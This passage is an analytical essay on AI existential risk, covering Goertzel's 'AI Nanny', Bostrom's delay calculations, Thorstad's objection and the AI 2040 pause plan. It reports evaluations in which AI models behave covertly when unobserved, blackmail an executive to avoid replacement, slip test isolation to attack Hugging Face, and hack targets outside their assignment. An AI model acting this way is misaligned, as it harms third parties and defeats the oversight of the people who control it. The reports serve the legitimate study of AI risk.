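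*Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), by Goertzel and Joel Pitt, argues for building AI in the open, so that many people can find its flaws and no small group can control it. But openness also gives careless people access to the designs. Suppose three secretive groups are working on superintelligence and each has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake. If the mistakes are independent, humanity has a 73% chance of survival. If open publication brings the number of groups to thirty, it has to reduce each group's risk from 10% to about 1% to keep the chance of survival the same. Openness is an excellent way to find bugs in software that people can repair after release, but it is much riskier if Yudkowsky is right that humanity may not survive the first serious failure.

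Goertzel's other proposal accepts more of Yudkowsky's worry. In 2012 he asked whether humanity should build an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat more intelligent than people, with worldwide surveillance and the power to stop anyone from developing dangerous technology. It would be strongly inhibited from changing its goals or rapidly making itself smarter. It would also have to avoid actions that most people opposed, and hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Humanity could use the delay to work out how to make that successor safe.

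Almost everything on this list is an alignment problem. The Nanny's builders would have to make it understand what people object to, keep its goals stable, and ensure that it gives up power on schedule. A mistake might be impossible to correct. Goertzel could reply that an AI with limited intelligence and a limited job is easier to align than an unlimited superintelligence, which is plausible, but its builders would still have to solve some of the alignment problem first. Even a successful Nanny would be a world government with total surveillance, with the same dangers as Bostrom's similar proposals.

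The sociologist Steve Fuller makes a more basic objection. Writing for IEET, he called Bostrom's fear of superintelligence "un-transhumanist in spirit" because Bostrom treats risk as a threat rather than an opportunity. Fuller thinks a disaster that kills many people is much more likely than one that kills everyone. He points to useful innovations that came out of Cold War planning, and expects people to merge with their machines. But he gives no reason to expect that the kind of AI Yudkowsky describes would leave survivors to benefit from planning for life after a disaster, or enough time for people to merge with machines.

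### Learning alignment from capable systems

The objection that has most influenced the AI companies is that researchers can learn to align capable systems only by working with them. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made it in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*. He thought anyone trying to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected the solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a team that insisted on solving it first would probably lose the race. Another reader replied that there is no point in building powerful AI sooner unless the plan leads to a good outcome.

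Legg has been right about research methods. Nobody in 2002 could have tested whether a language model tends to deceive its users. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI and the safety group Apollo Research trained the model o3 to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking instructions or hiding information. The share of cases in which it acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model sometimes recognised that researchers were testing it, which itself made covert actions less frequent, so they could not tell how much of the improvement would remain when the model believed nobody was checking. Yudkowsky had raised this problem against Hibbard, and the researchers detected it because they had a capable model to study.

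AI systems can also do some alignment research. In August 2026 Anthropic reported on automated alignment researchers, which are AI agents built for this purpose. If they become reliable, a company could run thousands of copies, and growth in capability would speed up alignment research. This would undermine Yudkowsky's claim that capability can advance without alignment. The method is most promising for problems where people can check the answer, for example by measuring whether a new technique catches errors that researchers planted. It is least trustworthy for predicting whether a superintelligence would remain safe once nobody could correct it, because people cannot test the answer in advance and would be relying on systems whose own alignment is uncertain.

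The objection therefore supports working with systems whose failures people can survive, but not building a more powerful one before anyone understands the present one. Yudkowsky could accept most of this in principle. He disagrees with the companies about whether they will recognise the last safe system when they reach it, and whether they will stop there.

### The evidence of 2025 and 2026

Researchers can now test some of Yudkowsky's predictions on real systems. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave 16 AI models access to the email of a fictional company. In one test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs. One would expect this behaviour if most goals make self-preservation useful. But the researchers had built a scenario that left the model few other options,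 and they knew of no such case in real use.

Earlier evidence involved invented companies, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked a real one, the AI company Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but large numbers of them communicated through an unauthorised channel, and hundreds joined the attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on the attack in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

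The incident fits Yudkowsky's account in one important way. The agents' apparent aim was trivial, and nobody had designed them to hate Hugging Face, but breaking into a real company was useful to them. This is evidence that the second step of his argument applies to present systems. However, the attack killed nobody, and OpenAI contained the agents after discovering what they had done, which is evidence against the assumption that the first serious misbehaviour will come from a system that nobody can stop.

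The UK government's AI Security Institute found a related problem in simulations, according to The Next Web. The institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the filters against hacking requests switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the filters might have prevented some of the attacks. Still, the newer model was clearly worse in this test, which is hard to reconcile with the young Yudkowsky's belief that intelligence brings morality.

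Developers' own safety assessments are more reassuring. Anthropic's *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might act on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, and rated the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". The company gave a similar rating to Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. It based these judgements partly on tests that found no consistent hidden goals, and partly on the models' limited ability to carry out a long, complicated plan undetected.

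Such ratings are good evidence that those models were not about to destroy humanity, though the companies that wrote the ratings also sell the models. They are weak evidence about a superintelligence, because the models were rated low partly for not being capable enough to do much damage, and a more capable successor would have to be safe for another reason. Yudkowsky predicts that weak systems will be manageable, so he can accept every one of these ratings. The ratings therefore cannot refute him, and his case would be stronger if he could say what observation of a weaker system would prove him wrong.

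### How much research goes into safety

Estimates of the share of AI research devoted to safety depend heavily on the definition of safety. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, counted about 30,000 articles on AI safety published from 2017 to 2022, roughly 2% of all AI research. Its broad definition includes work that makes an image classifier harder to fool. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues put the share at 1% to 3% of publications. They wanted large companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

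Counting people gives a better idea of the effort Yudkowsky cares about. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 500 on other aspects, such as policy. Even technical AI safety is broader than the alignment of superintelligence. None of these figures covers AI companies' unpublished work in 2026, so the present share could be higher or lower.

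In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. The company dissolved the team less than a year later, and *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

In a simple model, alignment takes a tenth as much work as building a superintelligence, and researchers make steady progress on both. If 2% of researchers work on alignment and the rest on capability, alignment will take about five times as long. For both groups to finish together, about 9% would have to work on alignment. If alignment took half as much work as capability, the figure would be 33%, which is also the share that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues recommended.

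Nobody knows how much work alignment will take, and alignment research overlaps with research that makes AI more capable. Companies began training language models on human ratings partly to make them safer, but this also made the models much more useful and profitable. Such work counts as safety research but also brings superintelligence closer. Funders who accept Yudkowsky's argument would therefore have to consider more than total spending on safety, and favour work that helps people understand or control AI more than it helps them build it. Some of that work may also have to be done in sequence, with each experiment depending on the result of the last. If so, more money would not speed it up much, and only slower progress in capability would give researchers enough time.

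## Speed or safety: Bostrom's calculations of 2003 and 2026

A slower pace would give alignment researchers more time, but would also delay any medicine that superintelligence might make possible. Bostrom has twice calculated how long a delay would be justified. In 2003 he counted everyone who might ever live, and found that a small gain in safety justifies a delay of millions of years. When he counted only people already alive, in 2026, he found that they should often accept a high risk of extinction rather than wait more than a few years.

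### Lives lost per second

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) begins by noting that no one is using the energy that stars give off. An advanced civilisation could use it to support people with happy lives, so every delay in settling space means that some of those people never exist. Bostrom estimates the number of such people for the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way.

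He assumes that the supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars and that a planet-sized computer drawing on one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human mind would take about 10¹⁷ operations per second or fewer. All the stars together could therefore run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. If each life lasts a century, a century's delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is roughly 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

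For readers who doubt that a person could exist in a computer, he repeats the calculation with 10 billion biological humans around each star. The supercluster would then hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean the loss of more than ten trillion lives.

Bostrom assumes that these lives would be worth living. He also assumes that their value adds up, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy or because it comes later. Someone who thinks that nobody loses anything when a happy person never comes into existence will reject the calculation, however many lives are possible.

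### Why safety outweighs speed

By these figures, bringing settlement forward by one second would create more lives than any charity could hope to save. Bostrom still argues that preventing extinction matters more than speeding up technology, because a delay would lose only a tiny part of the very long future that extinction would lose entirely.

Suppose the stars stay usable for T years and humanity has a chance p of surviving to settle them. A delay of D years that raises this chance by one percentage point is worthwhile if

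(p + 0.01)(T − D) > pT

which means that D must be less than 0.01T/(p + 0.01). Galaxies last for billions of years. With T at one billion and p close to 1, D can be about 10 million years, and it can be longer if p is lower. Bostrom gives the result, "over 10 million years", without setting out the steps.

The numbers of stars and people cancel out of this comparison. Safety outweighs speed because the future could be so long. The result would be the same if humanity stayed in the solar system but could live there for a billion years.

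Bostrom correctly remarks that the loss from delay would still be enormous with some discounting of future goods, but even mild discounting changes how much delay a gain in safety is worth. At 1% a year, each year of delay shrinks the value of the whole future by 1%, so raising the chance of survival from 90% to 91% justifies a delay of only about 13 months. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting in moral questions, and his argument depends on that rejection.

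The delay also has to make people safer overall. If nuclear war and other existing dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of risk, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the risk from new technology by more than that. *Astronomical Waste* therefore supports maxipok, Bostrom's rule of avoiding existential disaster, but it does not show that following the rule always requires slower progress.

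### Thorstad's objection

In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), the philosopher David Thorstad challenged the assumption that humanity will have a very long future. He argued that if humanity faces a high risk of extinction in every century, it will probably not last long enough for its potential to matter much.

In Thorstad's simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

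v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, this comes to 4v, or only four centuries' worth of value.

Now suppose that people cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If they survive, they gain this century's v and can expect another v(1 − r)/r from later centuries, which together make v/r. The value of their effort is therefore

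fr × v/r = fv

The risk r cancels out because a higher risk gives people more to remove but also shortens the future they would save, and the two effects balance exactly. Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, one century of civilisation. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it. That is worth five years of civilisation, compared with ten million years in Bostrom's calculation.

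Five good years for the whole human population would still justify spending a great deal on safety. But other good causes can compete with a benefit of that size, and it would no longer be obvious that utilitarians should put existential risk above everything else.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through a "time of perils", after which the risk will fall sharply. If the danger lasts only this century and the risk then drops to q per century, the gain becomes fvr/q. By the same reasoning, the table shows the value, in units of v, of removing all of this century's 20% risk when the danger lasts longer.

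| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 1 century | 5 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no fall) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 20 | 9 | 1.3 |
| 0.01% | 2,000 | 820 | 30 |

The reply works only if the danger ends soon and the risk afterwards is extremely low. For a one-percentage-point reduction in risk to justify a delay of ten million years, as Bostrom calculated, the later risk would have to be about one in ten million per century. A typical mammal species lasts around a million years, which implies a risk about a thousand times higher.

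In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), Leopold Aschenbrenner gives one reason to expect the risk to fall. He suggests that humanity is advanced enough to build doomsday technologies but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection, so faster growth could shorten the dangerous period. Others expect that no single disaster could kill everyone once people live on many planets, but a hostile superintelligence might follow them, much as Joy feared that settlers would take dangerous technology with them. A friendly superintelligence might keep the risk close to zero for a very long time. Anyone who relies on this has to argue that people can build one safely and that it will keep working for millions of years.

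Transhumanists can also question whether v would stay constant. Thorstad considers steady growth in value, which helps only a little. If successive centuries are worth v, 2v, 3v and so on, the gain is fv/r, or 5fv at a risk of 20%. But on Bostrom's figures, a computer built around a single star could run 10²⁵ minds. Even at a 20% risk per century, humanity would have about a 51% chance of surviving three centuries, and if engineers could build such a computer around the sun by then, the value at stake would be immense. This reply works even if the risk never falls, but it requires very fast technological progress and simulated minds whose lives matter as much as human ones. Thorstad's objection is therefore much stronger against people who expect the future to resemble the present than against people who accept Bostrom's technological forecasts.

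### The dragon and the living

Bostrom also considered in 2003 the view that only effects on particular individuals matter. On this view, extinction would be bad because it would take an average of about 40 years from each of the six billion people alive at the time. Bostrom placed this harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing extinction would be very important, but someone who could do more good by fighting malaria should do that instead.

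Bostrom added that some people now alive might survive long enough to enjoy the benefits of space settlement, if a superintelligence or a breakthrough in ageing research came in time. He thought it unreasonable to put the chance below about 1%, because forecasters have such a poor record. Even a 1% chance could be extremely valuable if survival meant billions of years of experience with greatly expanded abilities. But people who die before the breakthrough get nothing from it, so someone who holds a person-affecting view has to weigh the risk of dying in a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age first.

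Bostrom made the case against ageing more vividly in *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (2005). A dragon demands ten thousand people a day to eat, and later a hundred thousand. The kingdom becomes efficient at delivering them by train, and some of the king's subjects argue that death by dragon is natural and even good for people. Engineers eventually build a missile that pierces the dragon's scales and kills it, and the king regrets not starting the project years earlier.

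Ageing causes roughly 100,000 deaths a day. If a treatment could prevent all of them, bringing it forward by one year would save about 36 million people. In a population of 8.2 billion, cutting the risk of extinction by about 0.45 percentage points would save the same number on average. If bringing the treatment forward by a year costs less than reducing the risk by that much, a funder who cares only about people now alive should choose research on ageing. A funder who accepts Bostrom's impersonal calculation should choose safety, because the same reduction in risk would then be worth millions of years of delay.

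The fable leaves out the hardest part of the choice, because the missile does not threaten to kill everyone in the kingdom. The fable is therefore a good argument for research on ageing with ordinary biology, and a weaker one for hurrying towards superintelligence, which might defeat ageing but might also cause extinction.

### Superintelligence as risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to people now alive and tries to calculate how long they should wait before building superintelligence. He compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, who may die during the operation but will certainly die without it, and he rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, so refusing to build superintelligence is not safe for people now alive either.

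In the simplest case, humanity either launches superintelligence immediately or never does. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age of a little over 30. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone at once, launching it increases life expectancy when

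(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or when x is below about 97%.

The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence extended the remaining 40 years only to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. Doubling the quality of life after launch raises the threshold from 97% to 98.6% with 1,400 years of life remaining, but from 33% to 67% with 60.

A patient can also postpone an operation until surgeons become more skilled. In Bostrom's next model, people die at a rate m₀ of 1/40 a year before launch and m₁ of 1/1,400 a year afterwards. The risk of catastrophe starts at p and falls as researchers make progress, at a continuous rate s. If launch happens after t years, the expected remaining lifespan is

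E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − pe^(−st))/m₁

The first term is the time people live before launch. The second is the life expectancy after a successful launch, multiplied by the chance of living until then and the chance that the launch goes well. The best delay is

t = (1/s) ln[p(m₀ + s)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If this is zero or negative, people should launch at once.

If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% of its value each year, the formula gives a delay of 9.4 years, by which time the risk is still about 19%. Waiting another year would improve the chance of a successful launch by about 2.3%, but about 2.5% of the people alive would die in the meantime. Under a person-affecting view, it can therefore be best to launch a machine with about a 19% chance of killing everyone.

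### How the best delay changes

The results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* depend on how fast safety improves and how much people value the distant future. The table compares slow and moderate safety progress at an initial risk of 50%. The delays come from Bostrom's tables, and the remaining risks follow from his formulas.

| Assumptions | Safety improves by 1% a year | Safety improves by 10% a year |
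|---|---|---|
| All years of life count equally | Launch at once, at 50% risk | Wait 9.4 years, until risk is 19% |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | Wait 29.1 years, until risk is 37% | Wait 11.3 years, until risk is 15% |
| Same discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once, at 50% risk | Wait 6.7 years, until risk is 25% |

When safety improves very slowly, the best delay is short because many people would die before waiting made a worthwhile difference. Very fast progress also leads to short delays, because the safety work is soon nearly finished. If safety improved by 90% a year and every year of life counted equally, the best delay would be 1.7 years. Discounting makes the centuries after a successful launch less attractive, so people have more reason to wait and protect the years they already expect. A better life after launch gives them more reason to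 launch sooner.

Most people would also refuse to toss a coin for a doubled lifespan or immediate death. Bostrom allows for this by making each additional year worth somewhat less than the one before. With discounting and a better life after launch, the best delay then rises to 4.4 years for slow progress and 8.4 years for moderate progress. The risk of extinction falls from 50% to 48% during the first delay and from 50% to 21% during the second.

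The constant death rate is a more serious problem. A rate of 1/40 gives the right average lifespan, but it means 2.5% of people die every year. The real proportion, based on Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, is about 0.75%, because much of the world's population is young. The simple model therefore greatly overstates deaths in the early years of a delay. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% annual progress, his formula gives a delay of eight months. With the real death rate, it gives about 11 years. That is somewhat too long, because the death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, but the best delay is still several years.

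People of different ages would also choose different dates. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, then by the formula, someone who expects to live another ten years should launch after about four months, at a risk of 48%. Someone with 60 years left should wait almost 13 years, until the risk is 13%. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

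Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for later, but his 2003 assumptions allow a rough estimate. Suppose the risk again starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and a successful launch secures a billion years of settled space. The best delay is then about 170 years if nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime. It is about 38 years if other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year and superintelligence would remove them. Nobody can expect safety research to keep reducing the risk at the same rate for that long, so the exact figures mean little. But switching to the impersonal view still lengthens the best delay from years to decades or centuries.

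### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety once researchers have a system capable of becoming superintelligent. Until then, they have to study weaker systems. Once they have the real one, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities in their own work. He expects progress to slow after they have solved the easier problems.

In one scenario, the system already exists. The risk that it causes extinction falls at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. Whether the risk starts at 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, when the fast progress ends. The risk has then fallen by almost half, so a system that began at 50% still has about a 26% chance of causing extinction.

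In another scenario, developers would normally need five years to build the system, and safety would improve by 10% a year until it is built. If the initial risk is 20% and they can choose their speed, they should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. They would launch 3.7 years earlier than on the normal schedule without a pause. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before they put it to full use.

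Safety tests would help the people in charge decide when to stop waiting, but only if they are willing to act on bad results. Bostrom models a test that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five, so the test is good at exposing very dangerous systems but poor at distinguishing a 10% risk from a 20% one. In the scenario where the system already exists and its risk is unknown, testing lengthens the average pause from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%.

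Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and then pause before launching it assumes that developers can keep it contained while they study it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and a more capable system might cause a catastrophe before anyone decided to launch it. If so, building it sooner would bring forward the danger as well as the safety research.

Competition also limits how long a pause can last. Bostrom is most favourable to a pause by the leading developer alone, because it would need no new authority and would end when a rival caught up. But he puts the present lead at a few months, while the best pause in his example lasts 16 months. A pause longer than the lead would need rivals to agree or governments to step in. He worries that a government moratorium might exempt the military, and that an international ban could become permanent or lead to a totalitarian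 system of enforcement. Hardware might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended.

### Preferences and consent

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström accuses Bostrom of arguing for a reckless policy while leaving himself a way to disown it. He calls the analysis's restriction to people now alive "a kind of deniability clause". Bostrom can answer that he only worked out what one moral view implies, but Häggström holds him responsible for choosing to publish that analysis first and postponing the impersonal one.

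Bostrom states the limits of his analysis clearly. He writes that it "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", and in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he says that he would not endorse the person-affecting view, all things considered, but sees it as one component of a more complicated ethics. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but the slogan about harbours is easier to remember than the list of exclusions, and Häggström fears that policymakers will take the paper literally.

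Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts years of good life and mostly ignores what people want. He thinks the average person, if offered a chance to live to 1,000 in exchange for a 20% or even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse, would consider the question mad. People may care about their grandchildren's children or about humanity continuing, which a calculation about their own lifespans leaves out. Bostrom does discuss people's concern for relatives, but only for those already alive. He argues that the old want a longer delay for the sake of the young and the young want a shorter one for the sake of the old, so the two preferences roughly cancel.

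One commenter in the discussion applied the same reasoning to earlier generations. They too were going to die, so by that logic they should have gambled everyone's survival on any sufficiently promising route to immortality, and humanity might not have lasted until now. This is a strong objection to using the person-affecting view alone, but it is weaker against Bostrom's more modest position, which treats the interests of the living as one consideration among several.

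Häggström's best point is that a heart patient consents to the operation and risks only their own life, whereas launching superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone, including young and healthy people who, on Bostrom's own analysis, have good reason to wait. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that one can analyse a choice without saying who should make it. That is true of the calculation, but much of the surgery analogy's appeal comes from the patient's consent.

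### Longer lives without superintelligence

Readers have also complained that Bostrom barely models progress against ageing by other means. He does consider what would happen if the death rate before launch fell to 1/1,400 a year as soon as the system existed. If the system already exists and starts with a 50% risk, this lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years, or to 14.9 years if people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. But he does not estimate how likely such a fall is or include that chance in his main results.

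The simplest calculation would change if people now alive had even a modest chance of reaching a life expectancy of 1,400 years through ordinary medical research. If that chance is 20%, their life expectancy without superintelligence is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 1,400, or 312 years, and the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 78%. If the chance is 50%, the highest acceptable risk falls to 49%.

Bostrom answers that progress against ageing has been slow and that an effective treatment might take a long time to reach most people. He may be right to give such a treatment a low probability. He agrees, however, that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait for superintelligence. Funding conventional research on ageing would therefore also reduce what people now alive stand to lose by waiting for safer AI, because fewer of them would die during a pause.

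### The proposal to wait until 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, published *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), a plan for a much longer delay than Bostrom's models usually favour. *AI 2040* describes how the American and Chinese governments could postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group recommends this scenario but does not predict that it will happen.

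In the scenario, the two governments agree in 2029 to stop developing new models but keep using existing ones, according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Most other countries join them by 2030. For the next five years, AI systems improve but do not surpass the best human experts. Researchers then keep that limit in place until 2039 while they learn to train honest AI and verify that it is safe. Governments relax the limit from 2040.

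AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* also calls for public AI research and for dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", a term modelled on nuclear deterrence. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Axios that companies should be transparent about everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

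ITmedia reports that the authors put the risk of human extinction from AI at 10% to 30%. With a starting risk of 20% and 10% annual progress, Bostrom's basic formula gives an optimal wait of eight months, but using the real death rate gives a wait close to the ten years they propose. At the present rate, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of the population, would die during those years. If one simply counts the lives of people now alive, the plan has to reduce the risk of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, for instance from 20% to below 12.5%.

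The plan would not postpone all the benefits of AI. During the slowdown the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to a summary of a Kokotajlo interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Expert-level AI might also find treatments for ageing and other diseases, which would reduce the number of deaths during the wait. In Bostrom's terms, developers would still approach the harbour fairly quickly but spend about a decade outside it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also want to wait for a reason that Bostrom's calculations leave out, which is to prevent a few companies or governments from gaining irreversible power. That could happen even if superintelligence did exactly what its makers intended.

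Semafor reports that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, have already criticised the proposal. Its weakest point is the agreement between the United States and China, because for more than ten years each country would have to trust inspectors to find secret projects. Kokotajlo accepts that governments will probably not listen, but told Axios that it is still worth recommending what would actually be good.

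## Whether failing to become posthuman counts as a catastrophe

Kokotajlo and colleagues propose postponing superintelligence for ten years. Permanently giving up superintelligence and every other route to posthuman life would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, even if everyone lived a long and peaceful life. Critics object that this definition judges disaster for everyone by a transhumanist ideal and distorts decisions about which research to fund or ban.

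### Permanent stagnation

*Existential Risks* classes disasters in which people survive but never become posthuman as "crunches". One of these is "technological arrest", the possibility that the transition to posthumanity is too difficult. Another is a world government, or any other stable society, that stops technological progress, as in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Bostrom also counts the failure to develop a technological civilisation as an existential disaster, so he concludes that humanity could not avoid such a disaster without technology.

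In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom replaced the crunches with "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity. By maturity he means economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum achievable. A mature civilisation could settle space, redesign human biology and build sentient digital minds. He adds that permanently ruling out such changes to human nature "may itself constitute an existential catastrophe".

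Bostrom also says that an existential catastrophe is not by definition bad. One could therefore agree that a society had stagnated permanently and still deny that anything had gone wrong. But maxipok is a rule to avoid every existential catastrophe, and it does not distinguish permanent stagnation from extinction.

Counting a contented society as an existential catastrophe also fits poorly with other parts of his account. In the later paper, an existential risk has to be "crushing", meaning that it causes death or a permanent and drastic fall in quality of life. In 2002 he required a harm that kills people or keeps them from living the sort of life they aspire to. People who live well and have no wish to become posthuman suffer neither kind of harm. They have lost something only by comparison with the lives posthumans might have had in their place.

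### A million good years

Suppose that a population of eight billion lives in peace and good health for a million years. Each person lives for 80 years, and nobody is enhanced. About 100 trillion people would live in this society, more than 800 times as many as have lived so far.

Whether a transhumanist considers a society's failure to become posthuman a catastrophe depends on whether the failure is permanent. Bostrom describes a delay of even several million years as "brief", so it is not a catastrophe if the society then changes course and its descendants become posthuman. If they never do, the society has stagnated permanently. He estimates that humanity's descendants could live at least 10⁵² lives of ordinary length, mostly as digital minds, and the stagnant society would have achieved about one part in 10³⁸ of that.

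Someone who cares only about extinction would call the society a success for as long as it lasted. But this person would have to count the future transhumanists hope for as a disaster if no humans remained in it. An extinction-only definition is therefore not neutral about enhancement either.

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp want researchers to separate risks that threaten a wide range of values from those that matter only on one view of human potential. A plural definition would count only the first group as existential. Whether failing to become posthuman is a catastrophe would then depend on why a society stays as it is. If each generation is free to choose enhancement and declines, there is no catastrophe. If rulers crush anyone who tries it, there may be one, because people who value freedom would object as strongly as transhumanists.

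| Definition | Verdict on the society | Research to fund |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanist | A catastrophe if it never becomes posthuman | Protection against extinction, along with enhancement, space settlement and safe superintelligence |
| Extinction-only | No catastrophe while humans survive | Protection against pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and hostile AI |
| Plural | No catastrophe if people can still change course | The same protection, along with ways to prevent permanent tyranny and to learn what people want |

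All three groups would pay for protection, and the society would need it. Cremer and Kemp report a best guess that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is 0 to 0.05% per century. At 0.05%, the chance of surviving 10,000 centuries is only about 0.7%. If people cut the risk to a tenth of that, the chance rises to 61%.

The philosopher Toby Ord warns that if humanity stopped developing technology, natural risks would eventually destroy it. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody has shown that present technology and better use of resources would fail to protect people. They also see no reason why developing defences against asteroids and supervolcanoes would require developing everything else. Ord's warning is reasonable for a society that abandons all technical research, but one that refuses only enhancement can still build telescopes and rockets.

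### The "techno-utopian approach"

Cremer and Kemp trace Bostrom's definition to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome is the one with the most total wellbeing, so creating a happy person counts as much as making an existing person equally happy. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations people ought to choose whatever is likely to be best for the very distant future. For someone who holds all three beliefs, a society that never becomes posthuman has lost almost everything of value.

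Few people appear to hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers identified with consequentialism, which is much broader than total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of respondents were men. Nobody knows how many people in the wider public would accept transhumanist premises.

Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that an unpopular view may still be true. They object to relying on it alone when philosophers disagree so much, and to letting a small group decide which risks everyone else should run. These objections are stronger against a policy than against a research paper, since scholars are free to study the consequences of unusual values. But scholars in this field also advise governments, and a minister who reads that a policy would reduce existential risk may not realise that the term covers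 more than death.

Cremer and Kemp's other main worry is that the approach could justify dangerous actions. Bostrom calculates that the Earth could support another 10¹⁶ human lives, so reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Anyone who took this literally might sacrifice millions of living people for a reduction in risk too small to measure. Cremer and Kemp do not accuse Bostrom's followers of wanting this, but they point out that Marx did not intend communism to justify brutal dictatorships either.

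Cremer and Kemp fear in particular that governments will use the threat of extinction to seize emergency powers, and they think Bostrom's proposals for surveillance and pre-emptive force invite this. The danger of nuclear war, for example, led the United States to give one person, the president, the power to launch its weapons. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died when governments used more emergency provisions, even after the researchers allowed for the size of the disaster. This is only a correlation, and governments that are coping badly may be more likely to use emergency powers.

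The danger is real, but it comes mainly from multiplying an enormous total of future lives by a tiny probability that nobody can check, rather than from transhumanism. Bostrom's figure of 10¹⁶ lives covers only biological humans on Earth over the next billion years. A total utilitarian who wanted everyone to remain human could use it to justify the same sacrifice.

Transhumanism contributes to what Cremer and Kemp describe as a trap. Bostrom thinks dangerous technologies may make worldwide surveillance necessary, but he also counts a permanent halt to progress as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp propose escaping the trap by taking bans more seriously. They cite the 1976 convention against using environmental modification as a weapon, which seems to have curtailed research on weather warfare.

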